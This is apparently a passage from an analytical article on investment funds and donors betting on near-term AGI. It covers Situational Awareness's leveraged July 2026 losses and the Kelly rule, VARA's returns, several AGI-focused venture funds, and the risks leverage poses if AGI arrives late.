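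This second explanation requires $66 billion of positions (three times $22 billion), but the fund's Form 13F for June listed only $20.24 billion, including options at notional value. Most of the positions would have to be short sales, Asian shares and other bets that don't appear on the form. The fund did own shares in SK Hynix, a Korean memory-chip maker, but the size of that holding isn't public. If the fund still had the bets against chip makers that it listed in March, their gains would have reduced the July loss. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much the fund had borrowed, but they fit leverage of about three better than four or five.

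### The Kelly rule

Betting too much can ruin someone even when the odds favour them, and anyone who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that share is 20%.

For an investor in shares, the equivalent rule is Merton's formula for how much to keep in one asset, with the measure of caution set to one:

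$$L^* = \frac{\mu-r}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $L^*$ is the best multiple of capital to invest, and $\mu$, $r$ and $\sigma$ again stand for the expected return, the interest rate and volatility. If volatility is 50%, leverage of three makes sense only for someone who expects the shares to beat safe investments by 75 percentage points a year, and leverage of four only for someone who expects them to do so by 100 points.

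An investor certain that AI shares would rise 100-fold in five years could justify borrowing that much. But Aschenbrenner expected such gains only if markets came to expect AGI, and a chance of them justifies a much smaller bet than certainty would.

The formula also assumes that the investor can adjust the bet continuously as prices move. The fund couldn't do this in July because its positions were so large that its own selling moved the market. An investor following Kelly's rule never risks losing everything, because no later gain could recover the loss. So an investor who thought their shares could fall 35% before they could sell would keep leverage below about 2.9.

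Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson of the collapse was "You never go full Kelly". The article defines the phrase as seeking the highest possible return regardless of risk, which is more reckless than what Kelly recommended. But Asness's advice also applies to the actual Kelly rule, because nobody knows the expected return. An investor following the rule who overestimates the gap between the return on shares and the interest rate by a factor of two will bet twice the correct amount, and over the long run their money will grow no faster than in a savings account. Anyone whose expected return depends on when AGI arrives could easily be wrong by that much. Betting half the Kelly amount leaves room for this mistake and gives up only a quarter of the extra growth.

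### What the reported losses measure

News reports put the fund's losses at 65% to 78%, and comparing its filings would suggest 92%, but these figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 67% loss | The fund's return in July |
| 65% loss | Its return after fees from July to September |
| 88.5% gain | Its return after fees from January to September |
| 78% fall | Reported assets, from $45 billion to about $10 billion |
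| 92% fall | Holdings listed on Form 13F, from $20.24 billion in June to $1.58 billion in September |

The returns are consistent with each other. An investor with $100 in the fund at the start of 2026 had $539 at the end of June. The July loss cut this to about $178, which matches Aschenbrenner's statement that the fund was still up about 80% for the year. By the end of September the investor had

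$$\$539 \times (1-0.65) \approx \$189$$

which is the 88.5% gain that Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports from the November letter. The fund must therefore have gained about 6% in August and September. CTech's *25-year-old AI investor's $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check*, citing Reuters, applies the 67% to a public portfolio of about $16 billion. That can't be right if the other figures are, because only a 67% loss for the whole fund turns a 439% gain into one of about 80%.

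The fall in assets is harder to explain. If the fund had $45 billion of its own in early July, a 67% loss would have left nearly $15 billion, not $10 billion. Clients could have withdrawn the other $5 billion, though the lock-up would have stopped many of them. More likely, the $45 billion included some borrowed money. Faber called it a $24 billion fund, but the same loss would then have left about $8 billion. The best estimate is probably $30 billion, which a 67% loss would have reduced to about $10 billion. This is also close to the $29 billion implied by the Journal's June estimate and the fund's gain that month. If the fund had $30 billion, it lost about $20 billion, much less than the $35 billion reported in The Free Press.

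The fund sold most of the shares reported on its Form 13F and used the money to pay its debts. Sold shares disappear from the filing whether the fund made or lost money on them, so the drop in holdings doesn't measure the fund's investment return.

An investor's result depended heavily on when they joined. At the end of September, someone who had invested at launch still had between five and six times their money, while someone who had joined at the start of June had lost about half. Anyone who had joined on 1 July had lost 65% and would need a gain of 186% to break even.

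### What happened to the Anthropic stake

On the afternoon of 29 July, someone acting for the fund called David Mann, who runs a family office that owns Anthropic shares, and offered him part of the fund's Anthropic stake. Mann concluded that Aschenbrenner had to sell. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) bases this account on the Journal's reconstruction of the week.

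Despite that headline, the fund kept the stake. Dina's article describes an offer at a 20% discount with a 12-hour deadline. Anthropic had to approve any transfer of its shares, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some, including the venture capital firm Sequoia and the investment firm Greenoaks. Roytburg reports that the fund tried to sell a $3.5 billion slice, but the deal fell apart and the fund kept its whole stake. NDTV reports that the sale to Citadel let the fund keep all its stakes in private companies. In November, Hedgeweek still estimated the Anthropic stake at $5 billion.

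A sale would have cost the fund about $700 million through the discount on $3.5 billion, and the fund would have missed the rise in Anthropic's valuation from nearly $1 trillion in July to about $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. The fund first invested in Anthropic in early 2025, and its shares had risen about 14.8-fold, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，"AI股神"发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese report on the November letter.

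Aschenbrenner needed cash overnight and had already been selling everything else, so his attempt to sell most of his Anthropic stake is poor evidence that he had lost faith in the company. He still had the stake on Thursday because Citadel bought the public shares first, so keeping it isn't strong evidence of faith either.

### The fund after July

Aschenbrenner soon started investing again. Stanciuc reported on 6 August that the fund had made a new $400 million bet. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund's filing for the end of September shows more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. The fund also had about $91 million in four smaller holdings, three of them bitcoin miners. Much of the remaining $1 billion or so in the filing was probably call options, listed at notional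 value. The options were on familiar companies, including SanDisk, Bloom Energy and Nebius.

AI shares then fell again. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November. The filing doesn't show whether the fund kept its shares, but if it held the whole stake through October, it lost about $255 million, or 2.5% of its assets. In July, a 35% fall in its main holdings had nearly destroyed it. The October fall would have done less damage partly because SharonAI made up less than 5% of the fund, and partly because the fund had no loans, so no bank could respond to the losses by making it sell other holdings.

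Anthropic is now a much larger risk to the fund. Duprey reports that Aschenbrenner is keeping about half of the fund in the company, so a 30% fall in its shares would cost the fund about 15%. Hedgeweek described the fund as mostly private investments in mid-November, and as 70% public a week later. The change came from Anthropic's stock market listing in between, which moved the fund's largest holding from private to public. Aschenbrenner has indicated that he may reduce the stake, though he still thought the shares very attractive at the listing price.

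In July he promised to run the public portfolio without leverage "while we draw the lessons from these developments". By mid-November he was talking to banks about borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's summary of a Financial Times report. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending, but he had approached Jefferies, which had refused him before. He was also considering raising more money from investors in 2027. Hedgeweek calls the return to borrowing a significant reversal, though he had never promised to stop borrowing permanently.

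In his letter of 24 November, he is more cautious about both. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports that the fund isn't taking new money for now, and that he expects to sell short again one day and may borrow again at lower levels. He was looking for an experienced chief risk officer. The fund had about 30 employees, up from eight in a June filing. The letter told clients what to expect: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

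### A bolder forecast with less borrowing

The letter runs to 167 pages, two more than the essay that launched the fund, and its forecasts are more specific.

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Anthropic's AI, Claude, fully automates half of the company's research and development |
| November 2027 | It automates 95% |
| End of 2027 | AI researchers surpass human ones; OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $1 trillion a year, at the rate of sales by then |
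| 2028 | Full superintelligence |

He lost two-thirds of the fund in a month but hasn't pushed back the dates he gave in 2024. He thinks AI is already speeding up AI research, and cites figures such as OpenAI's eight days of AI agent work per human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信*, another Chinese account, reports that the fund's own model forecasts about three years of progress in 2027, measured at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six years.

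The dates are less certain than they look. 凤凰网 reports that Aschenbrenner concedes he assumed the curve behind the forecast for Claude rather than fitting it to data. The revenue forecast would require roughly sevenfold growth in about a year. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October, and professional investors mostly expect $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner also has a commercial reason to make bold forecasts, because he is writing to clients who have just lost a great deal, and he may want more money from them next year. But if he only wanted to keep them happy, he would probably avoid predictions they can check within seven months.

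His investments became safer even as his stated timeline became firmer. He apparently had not become much less sure of AGI between June and November, though his borrowing alone would suggest that he had. Some of the caution may not have been his choice, because at least one of his banks had stopped lending to him. The rest is consistent with him keeping his forecast but deciding to stake less on it.

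The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a sign of how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. But investors can accept much of the forecast and still doubt that the fund will profit from it. Duprey quotes Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS, who warns that competition between AI developers could push prices down faster than costs. In that case, AI could become as capable as Aschenbrenner expects while Anthropic's shares did badly. Elon Musk wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that the timing of an investment matters enormously when prices are so volatile.

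### Was the forecast wrong, or only the borrowing?

The Decoder and Stanciuc both blame the borrowing. Companies were still building data centres rapidly in July, as Aschenbrenner had predicted, and some of the shares recovered soon after he sold them. Citadel made a profit on what it bought, according to Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026). This profit is only limited evidence that the borrowing was to blame, since a buyer who pays more than 10% below market value can make money even if prices never recover. Funds with no view on AGI have also collapsed because of borrowing. CTech notes that Citadel had previously bought or rescued parts of three other troubled funds, including Amaranth, which had bet on energy prices in 2006.

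The July losses appear to have wiped out nearly everything the fund had gained by borrowing. If leverage of three turned a 146% rise into the fund's 439% gain, an investor who put $100 into the same positions without borrowing would have had $246 at the end of June and $172 after a 30% fall in July. The fund's clients had about $178 for every $100 invested. These figures ignore fees, interest and the private holdings. The investor without loans would also have kept the shares and could have waited for a recovery.

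But borrowing doesn't explain all of the losses. The fund's thesis included claims about companies as well as a date for AGI. In July investors sold the suppliers it favoured and bought the software companies it had bet against, and in October they turned against the suppliers again. The investors may be wrong, but the losses are evidence against his ability to predict markets, which is what clients were paying him to do.

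The losses and the earlier gains are equally weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because memory-chip shares can rise or fall by a third in a month without any change in what AI can do.

Borrowing that much, though, made sense only if Aschenbrenner expected prices to keep rising without a large interruption. That is a much stronger prediction than AGI arriving within a few years, and it turned out to be wrong. He had wanted the fund to be able to survive a year of stalled AI progress, but in July it barely survived a month of falling prices, even though progress hadn't stalled.

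### Short loans and a long forecast

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may have to wait two years to be proved right, but prime brokers can demand more collateral within days. The lock-up on clients' money didn't protect the fund from such demands. A borrower with a fixed-rate mortgage is much safer, since the bank normally can't ask for more money just because the house has lost value.

The longer the wait, the more likely a crash becomes along the way. Suppose that in any year there is a 15% chance of a fall large enough to wipe out a fund with leverage of three, which takes a drop of a third. Over four years the chance of at least one such fall is

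$$1-0.85^4 \approx 48\%$$

Even an investor whose four-year forecast was certain to come true would still have almost an even chance of being wiped out first, unless they sold in time. Large short-term loans are therefore a poor way to bet on a forecast about AGI, and better suited to a trader who expects prices to move soon and can get out quickly if they don't.

Call options are one alternative to borrowing, because their buyer never receives a margin call. If a share's price rises a long way, an option on it also gains much more in percentage terms than the share does, so the options in the September filing gave the fund some of the effect of leverage without any loans. But they will be worthless if the boom comes after they expire.

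If Aschenbrenner borrows again at lower levels, the risk will depend mainly on how much he borrows. A fund with positions worth 1.5 times its capital loses everything only if those positions fall by two-thirds. That would be extraordinary for a broad portfolio, but much less so for a single AI company. SharonAI's shares fell 63% in October and November alone.

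## Other funds and donors that invested on the expectation of AGI

Value Aligned Research Advisors (VARA), another hedge fund, owned many of the same shares as Situational Awareness in 2026, and its clients lost almost as much. VARA managed $26.4 billion at the end of June but is much less famous, partly because it has no website.

VARA is hard to classify. A fund counts as an AGI-thesis fund only if its published reason for its holdings is that AGI is coming soon. Maverick Capital, a hedge fund founded in 1993, has managers who believe strongly in AI. One of them, David Tykocinski, told Fortune (2026) in June that there might be an "air pocket" between the building of data centres and the productivity gains expected to follow. Seeing that risk doesn't require a view about AGI, and it was roughly what worried investors a month later. Jeff Wang, formerly of the venture capital firm Sequoia,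 has raised more than $1 billion for Augnition, a new technology fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Former Sequoia investor raises over $1bn for new tech hedge fund*. A technology fund can own AI companies simply because it expects their profits to grow.

### Value Aligned Research Advisors

Ben Hoskin and David Field run VARA from Princeton, New Jersey. Hoskin traded bonds and analysed software companies, and Field worked at the trading firm Hudson River Trading. With Intelligence's *Focus on AI companies fuels fastest-growing hedge fund managers in industry’s history* traces the firm to 2022, when it began managing a separate account that only bought shares. Its early clients were mainly philanthropic foundations. VARA launched its hedge fund in March 2025 with the partners' own money and had $1 billion of commitments within three months.

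Value Aligned Research Advisors (VARA) focuses on companies that should benefit from transformative AI, according to Hedgeweek's *AI hedge fund VARA loses 44% in July*. Its regulatory documents are vaguer. *What is Value Aligned Research Advisors?*, a post on the blog iter.ca, quotes a brochure in which VARA says it invests mainly in companies in the AI "space". The brochure also warns clients about "Artificial Intelligence takeover attempts", a risk few ordinary technology funds would mention. The blogger, an outsider, infers that the people behind VARA are mostly close to effective altruism and expect AI companies to use far more computing power fairly soon. The quoted passages don't say when AGI will arrive. On this evidence, VARA seems to be run by people who take AGI seriously, but it doesn't meet the strict definition.

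VARA's largest disclosed positions at the end of March 2026 were more conventional than Aschenbrenner's. Equibles' *Value Aligned Research Advisors, LLC* lists $3.4 billion in Nvidia, $2.3 billion in Alphabet, $2.1 billion in Amazon and $1.6 billion in the chip maker TSMC, followed by smaller AI suppliers such as CoreWeave and Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centres. Blarkad's *Value Aligned Research Advisors, LLC* puts the total at $20.7 billion, about double the figure three months earlier. Like all Form 13F figures, these amounts can include options at notional value. The three largest positions in the filing that iter.ca examined were call options, so the blog's estimate that VARA managed $9.94 billion was probably wrong.

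The hedge fund gained 113% in 2025. The next table shows the value of $100 invested at the start of 2026, using returns that With Intelligence and Hedgeweek reported and the October figures in EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports VARA Fund Lost 33% During October AI Stock Retreat* (2026).

| End of month, 2026 | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| April | $190 |
| June | $295 |
| July | $165 |
| October | $113 |

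Situational Awareness lost 65% between July and September. At the end of October, an investor who had joined the fund at launch still had about 2.4 times their money, but someone who had joined at the start of May had lost about 40%, and someone who had joined at the start of July had lost about 62%. At least some of these figures are for one class of shares, so other clients' results may differ slightly.

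VARA and Aschenbrenner's fund had 15 stocks in common in March, but these made up only about 27% of VARA's disclosed share portfolio, compared with 93% of his. Even if Aschenbrenner's forced selling had halved the price of all 15 in July, a fund with VARA's March portfolio and no loans would have lost about 13% on them. VARA lost 44%, so the rest must have come from its other shares, from options or borrowing, or from changes it had made since March.

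The amount VARA borrowed isn't public. In early November it told investors that it was "healthy and stable" and still had excess margin, meaning more collateral than its lenders and brokers required. Brokers can require collateral for short sales and some options as well as for loans, so this doesn't show how large any loans were. On 4 December, after rumours of liquidation, Insider Monkey's *Inside Wall Street’s Fastest-Growing AI Hedge Fund* described its portfolio as still concentrated in cloud companies, data centre builders and power suppliers.

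VARA seems to have avoided a forced sale on the scale of Aschenbrenner's. Spare collateral helps keep lenders from forcing a fund to sell, but it doesn't protect clients from investment losses, such as a 33% fall in a month when the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell less than 7%.

### Venture funds for a world with AGI

Mythos Ventures, a much smaller investor, has published the clearest investment thesis. The San Francisco venture capital firm was founded by Vishal Maini, who had worked at DeepMind, and announced a first fund of $14 million in about 2023. In its launch post, the firm predicts that, unless regulation prevents it, future AI will "exceed human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". It therefore looks for "AGI-proof" start-ups, whose business would survive competition from teams equipped with AGI. The firm gives no date for AGI, but it describes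 its strategy as one for the coming decade and expects much more general AI in the coming years, which is close enough to a short timeline to meet the definition.

The first investments only partly match the thesis. Monumental uses robots to carve stone, and a rival with better software would still need to build the factories. Elicit makes an AI research assistant, which might be one of the first products that a much better general model replaces. ValueBase estimates property values so that governments can tax land. AGI could presumably make those estimates, so the company's protection may come from its relationships with governments. The fund is small and can choose only among founders who will take its money, so its holdings are only a rough guide to what it believes.

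Former OpenAI staff started Zero Shot, which announced its first $20 million in April 2026. Three of its five partners, Evan Morikawa, Andrew Mayne and Shawn Jain, had worked at OpenAI, where Morikawa oversaw the launch of ChatGPT. *Zero Shot Fund*, an entry in the investor directory F4 Fund, gives the fund's thesis as "Investing in the Post-AGI World". It also lists the fund's size as $100 million, but that is the target.

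Zero Shot probably qualifies as an AGI-thesis fund, though the evidence is little more than a slogan. F4 Fund explains the slogan as meaning that AGI is "imminent or already here", but Zero Shot's partners may mean something looser. They avoid start-ups that let people build software by describing it to an AI, because they expect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take over that business. They have invested in Worktrace, which studies how office staff work to find tasks for AI agents, and in Foundry Robotics, which builds robotic assembly systems. But they doubt that robots can learn physical skills well enough from current kinds of training data. So they seem to expect AI to master office work well before factory work, and many people who don't expect AGI soon share that forecast.

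Investing in AI-safety companies shows concern about AI's safety, but it doesn't show when the investor expects AGI. Banks and hospitals will pay for tools that make AI reliable even if AGI is 40 years away. The entrepreneur David Langer founded one fund for such companies, Lionheart Ventures, in 2019. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes Lionheart's links to AI safety and effective altruism. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched another such fund, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, in 2025.

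Neither Mythos nor Zero Shot seems to have published its returns. Zero Shot is too young for its returns to mean much, since venture investments often take most of a decade to pay off.

### Donors who bought into DeepMind and Anthropic

Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment company, is one of Mythos's backers. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the largest donors to research on extinction risks and helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on them. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and sold his stake when Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

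Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given more to AI safety than almost anyone else.

Both men therefore owned part of a company building the technology while paying others to work on its risks. Critics object that this gives them a reason to want AI companies to succeed, and perhaps to favor rules that burden the companies' smaller rivals. Politico reported a version of this complaint in October 2023, in an article about Open Philanthropy's financial support for AI advisers in Congress.

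Tallinn said he wanted influence. He reasoned that if he stayed out, investors who cared less about safety would take his place, and that someone worried about AI could do more good from inside. By 2023 he no longer thought this had worked. He told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic's creation was also "proliferation". That March he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A pause would probably have reduced the value of his own shares, so he evidently cared about more than profit.

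The argument from influence also doesn't let an investor claim that their money made a large difference to safety but none to the race, unless they used their shareholding to change what the company did. If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, Tallinn didn't speed up AI, but he also can't take much credit for Anthropic's safety research. If they wouldn't have, he is partly responsible for both the research and the extra competition. There is little public evidence that either man used his shareholding to change what the company did.

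Moskovitz dealt with the conflict of interest more directly. According to press reports, he moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. This answers the charge that he stands to profit personally, but gains on the stake can still enlarge a charitable budget, so people who depend on that budget have a reason to hope Anthropic does well. Tallinn doesn't seem to have said publicly what he has done with his Anthropic shares since the listing.

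Some effective altruists argue that donors worried about AI should own AI shares, a strategy they call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more to spend on safety when the danger is greatest. The donor ends up poorer if AI stalls, but then has less to worry about. However, the extra money may arrive too late to be useful.

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies were the largest early investor with ties to effective altruism, putting about $500 million into Anthropic in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. The bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion at the time, and it later listed at about $1.5 trillion.

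None of these purchases is good evidence that the buyer expected AGI soon. In September 2022, staff at Bankman-Fried's Future Fund published an estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. They defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. A donor who accepted that estimate could still have bought Anthropic shares, either for influence or because a 20% chance of something so valuable justified the price.

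### If AGI came five years late

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that investors make fortunes through the size, running cost, time horizon and borrowing of a trade, and not by being right. A delay shows why these matter. Suppose an investor in 2026 expects AGI in 2030 and expects their shares to be worth ten times as much by then. The annual return would be

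$$10^{1/4}-1 \approx 78\%$$

If the same gain takes until 2035, nine years instead of four, the return is about 29% a year, which would still be excellent for almost any investor who could wait.

Waiting is much harder for a fund that has borrowed to invest. If a fund with leverage of three has a 15% chance of a ruinous fall each year, as assumed earlier, its chance of at least one such fall rises from 48% over four years to 77% over nine. Options expire and have to be replaced, so a fund that spent 10% of its remaining money on them each year would lose about 41% of its money during a five-year delay if they all expired worthless.

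| Investor | Borrowing | Holdings | When backers can withdraw | Main danger from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARA | Amount not public | Listed shares and options | Terms not public | Further crashes; expiring options |
| Situational Awareness, after July | None reported | Mostly listed shares, with Anthropic the largest | Many clients agreed to wait years | A fall in Anthropic's price |
| Mythos and Zero Shot | Probably none | Private start-ups | Usually after about ten years | Start-ups running out of money |
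| Tallinn and Moskovitz | None reported | Anthropic shares, if kept | No outside clients | A fall in Anthropic's price |

The donors are in the strongest position because they bought early enough to keep a large profit even if Anthropic lost most of its value, and no client or lender can make them sell.

Venture funds can also wait, but their companies may not be able to, because a start-up typically raises only enough money to last a year or two. If investors lose interest in AI during the delay, a company with a good long-term idea can fail in 2029 even if its first backers are patient. Mythos and Zero Shot are too small to keep funding many companies by themselves. A delay would, however, give a company like Foundry Robotics more time to build a business before competitors have AGI.

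If AGI arrives late, the reason for the delay matters more to VARA than its length. If AI products keep selling, technology companies will go on buying chips and electricity, and VARA's holdings could do very well. If AGI is late because progress has stalled, those companies may cut their spending quickly, and their suppliers would probably suffer first. VARA buys only listed shares and options, so it could sell as its view changed. A venture fund usually can't, because there may be no buyer for a struggling start-up.

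### The funds nobody hears about

These cases almost certainly make investing in AGI look more successful than it has been. If two AGI funds each started with $60 million, too little to have to file Form 13F, one might double its money, begin to file, and attract reporters and new clients, while the other might lose half and close without ever appearing in the data.

Luck can also produce a strong record. If 40 small funds had no skill, and each had a one-in-four chance of doubling in any year, about two or three would double two years running, and their founders could persuasively credit foresight. Venture capital has the same problem at the fundraising stage, since Zero Shot could announce its first $20 million, but a team that pitched the same idea and raised nothing would have had no reason to make an announcement.

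A fairer test would track every fund that set out to bet on AGI, from the start. Private funds in the US normally file a notice called Form D within 15 days of first taking investors' money, and those filings would include many funds that later failed. The form doesn't cover when the founders expect AGI, so someone would also have to find their original pitches. Teams that never raised money would still be missing.
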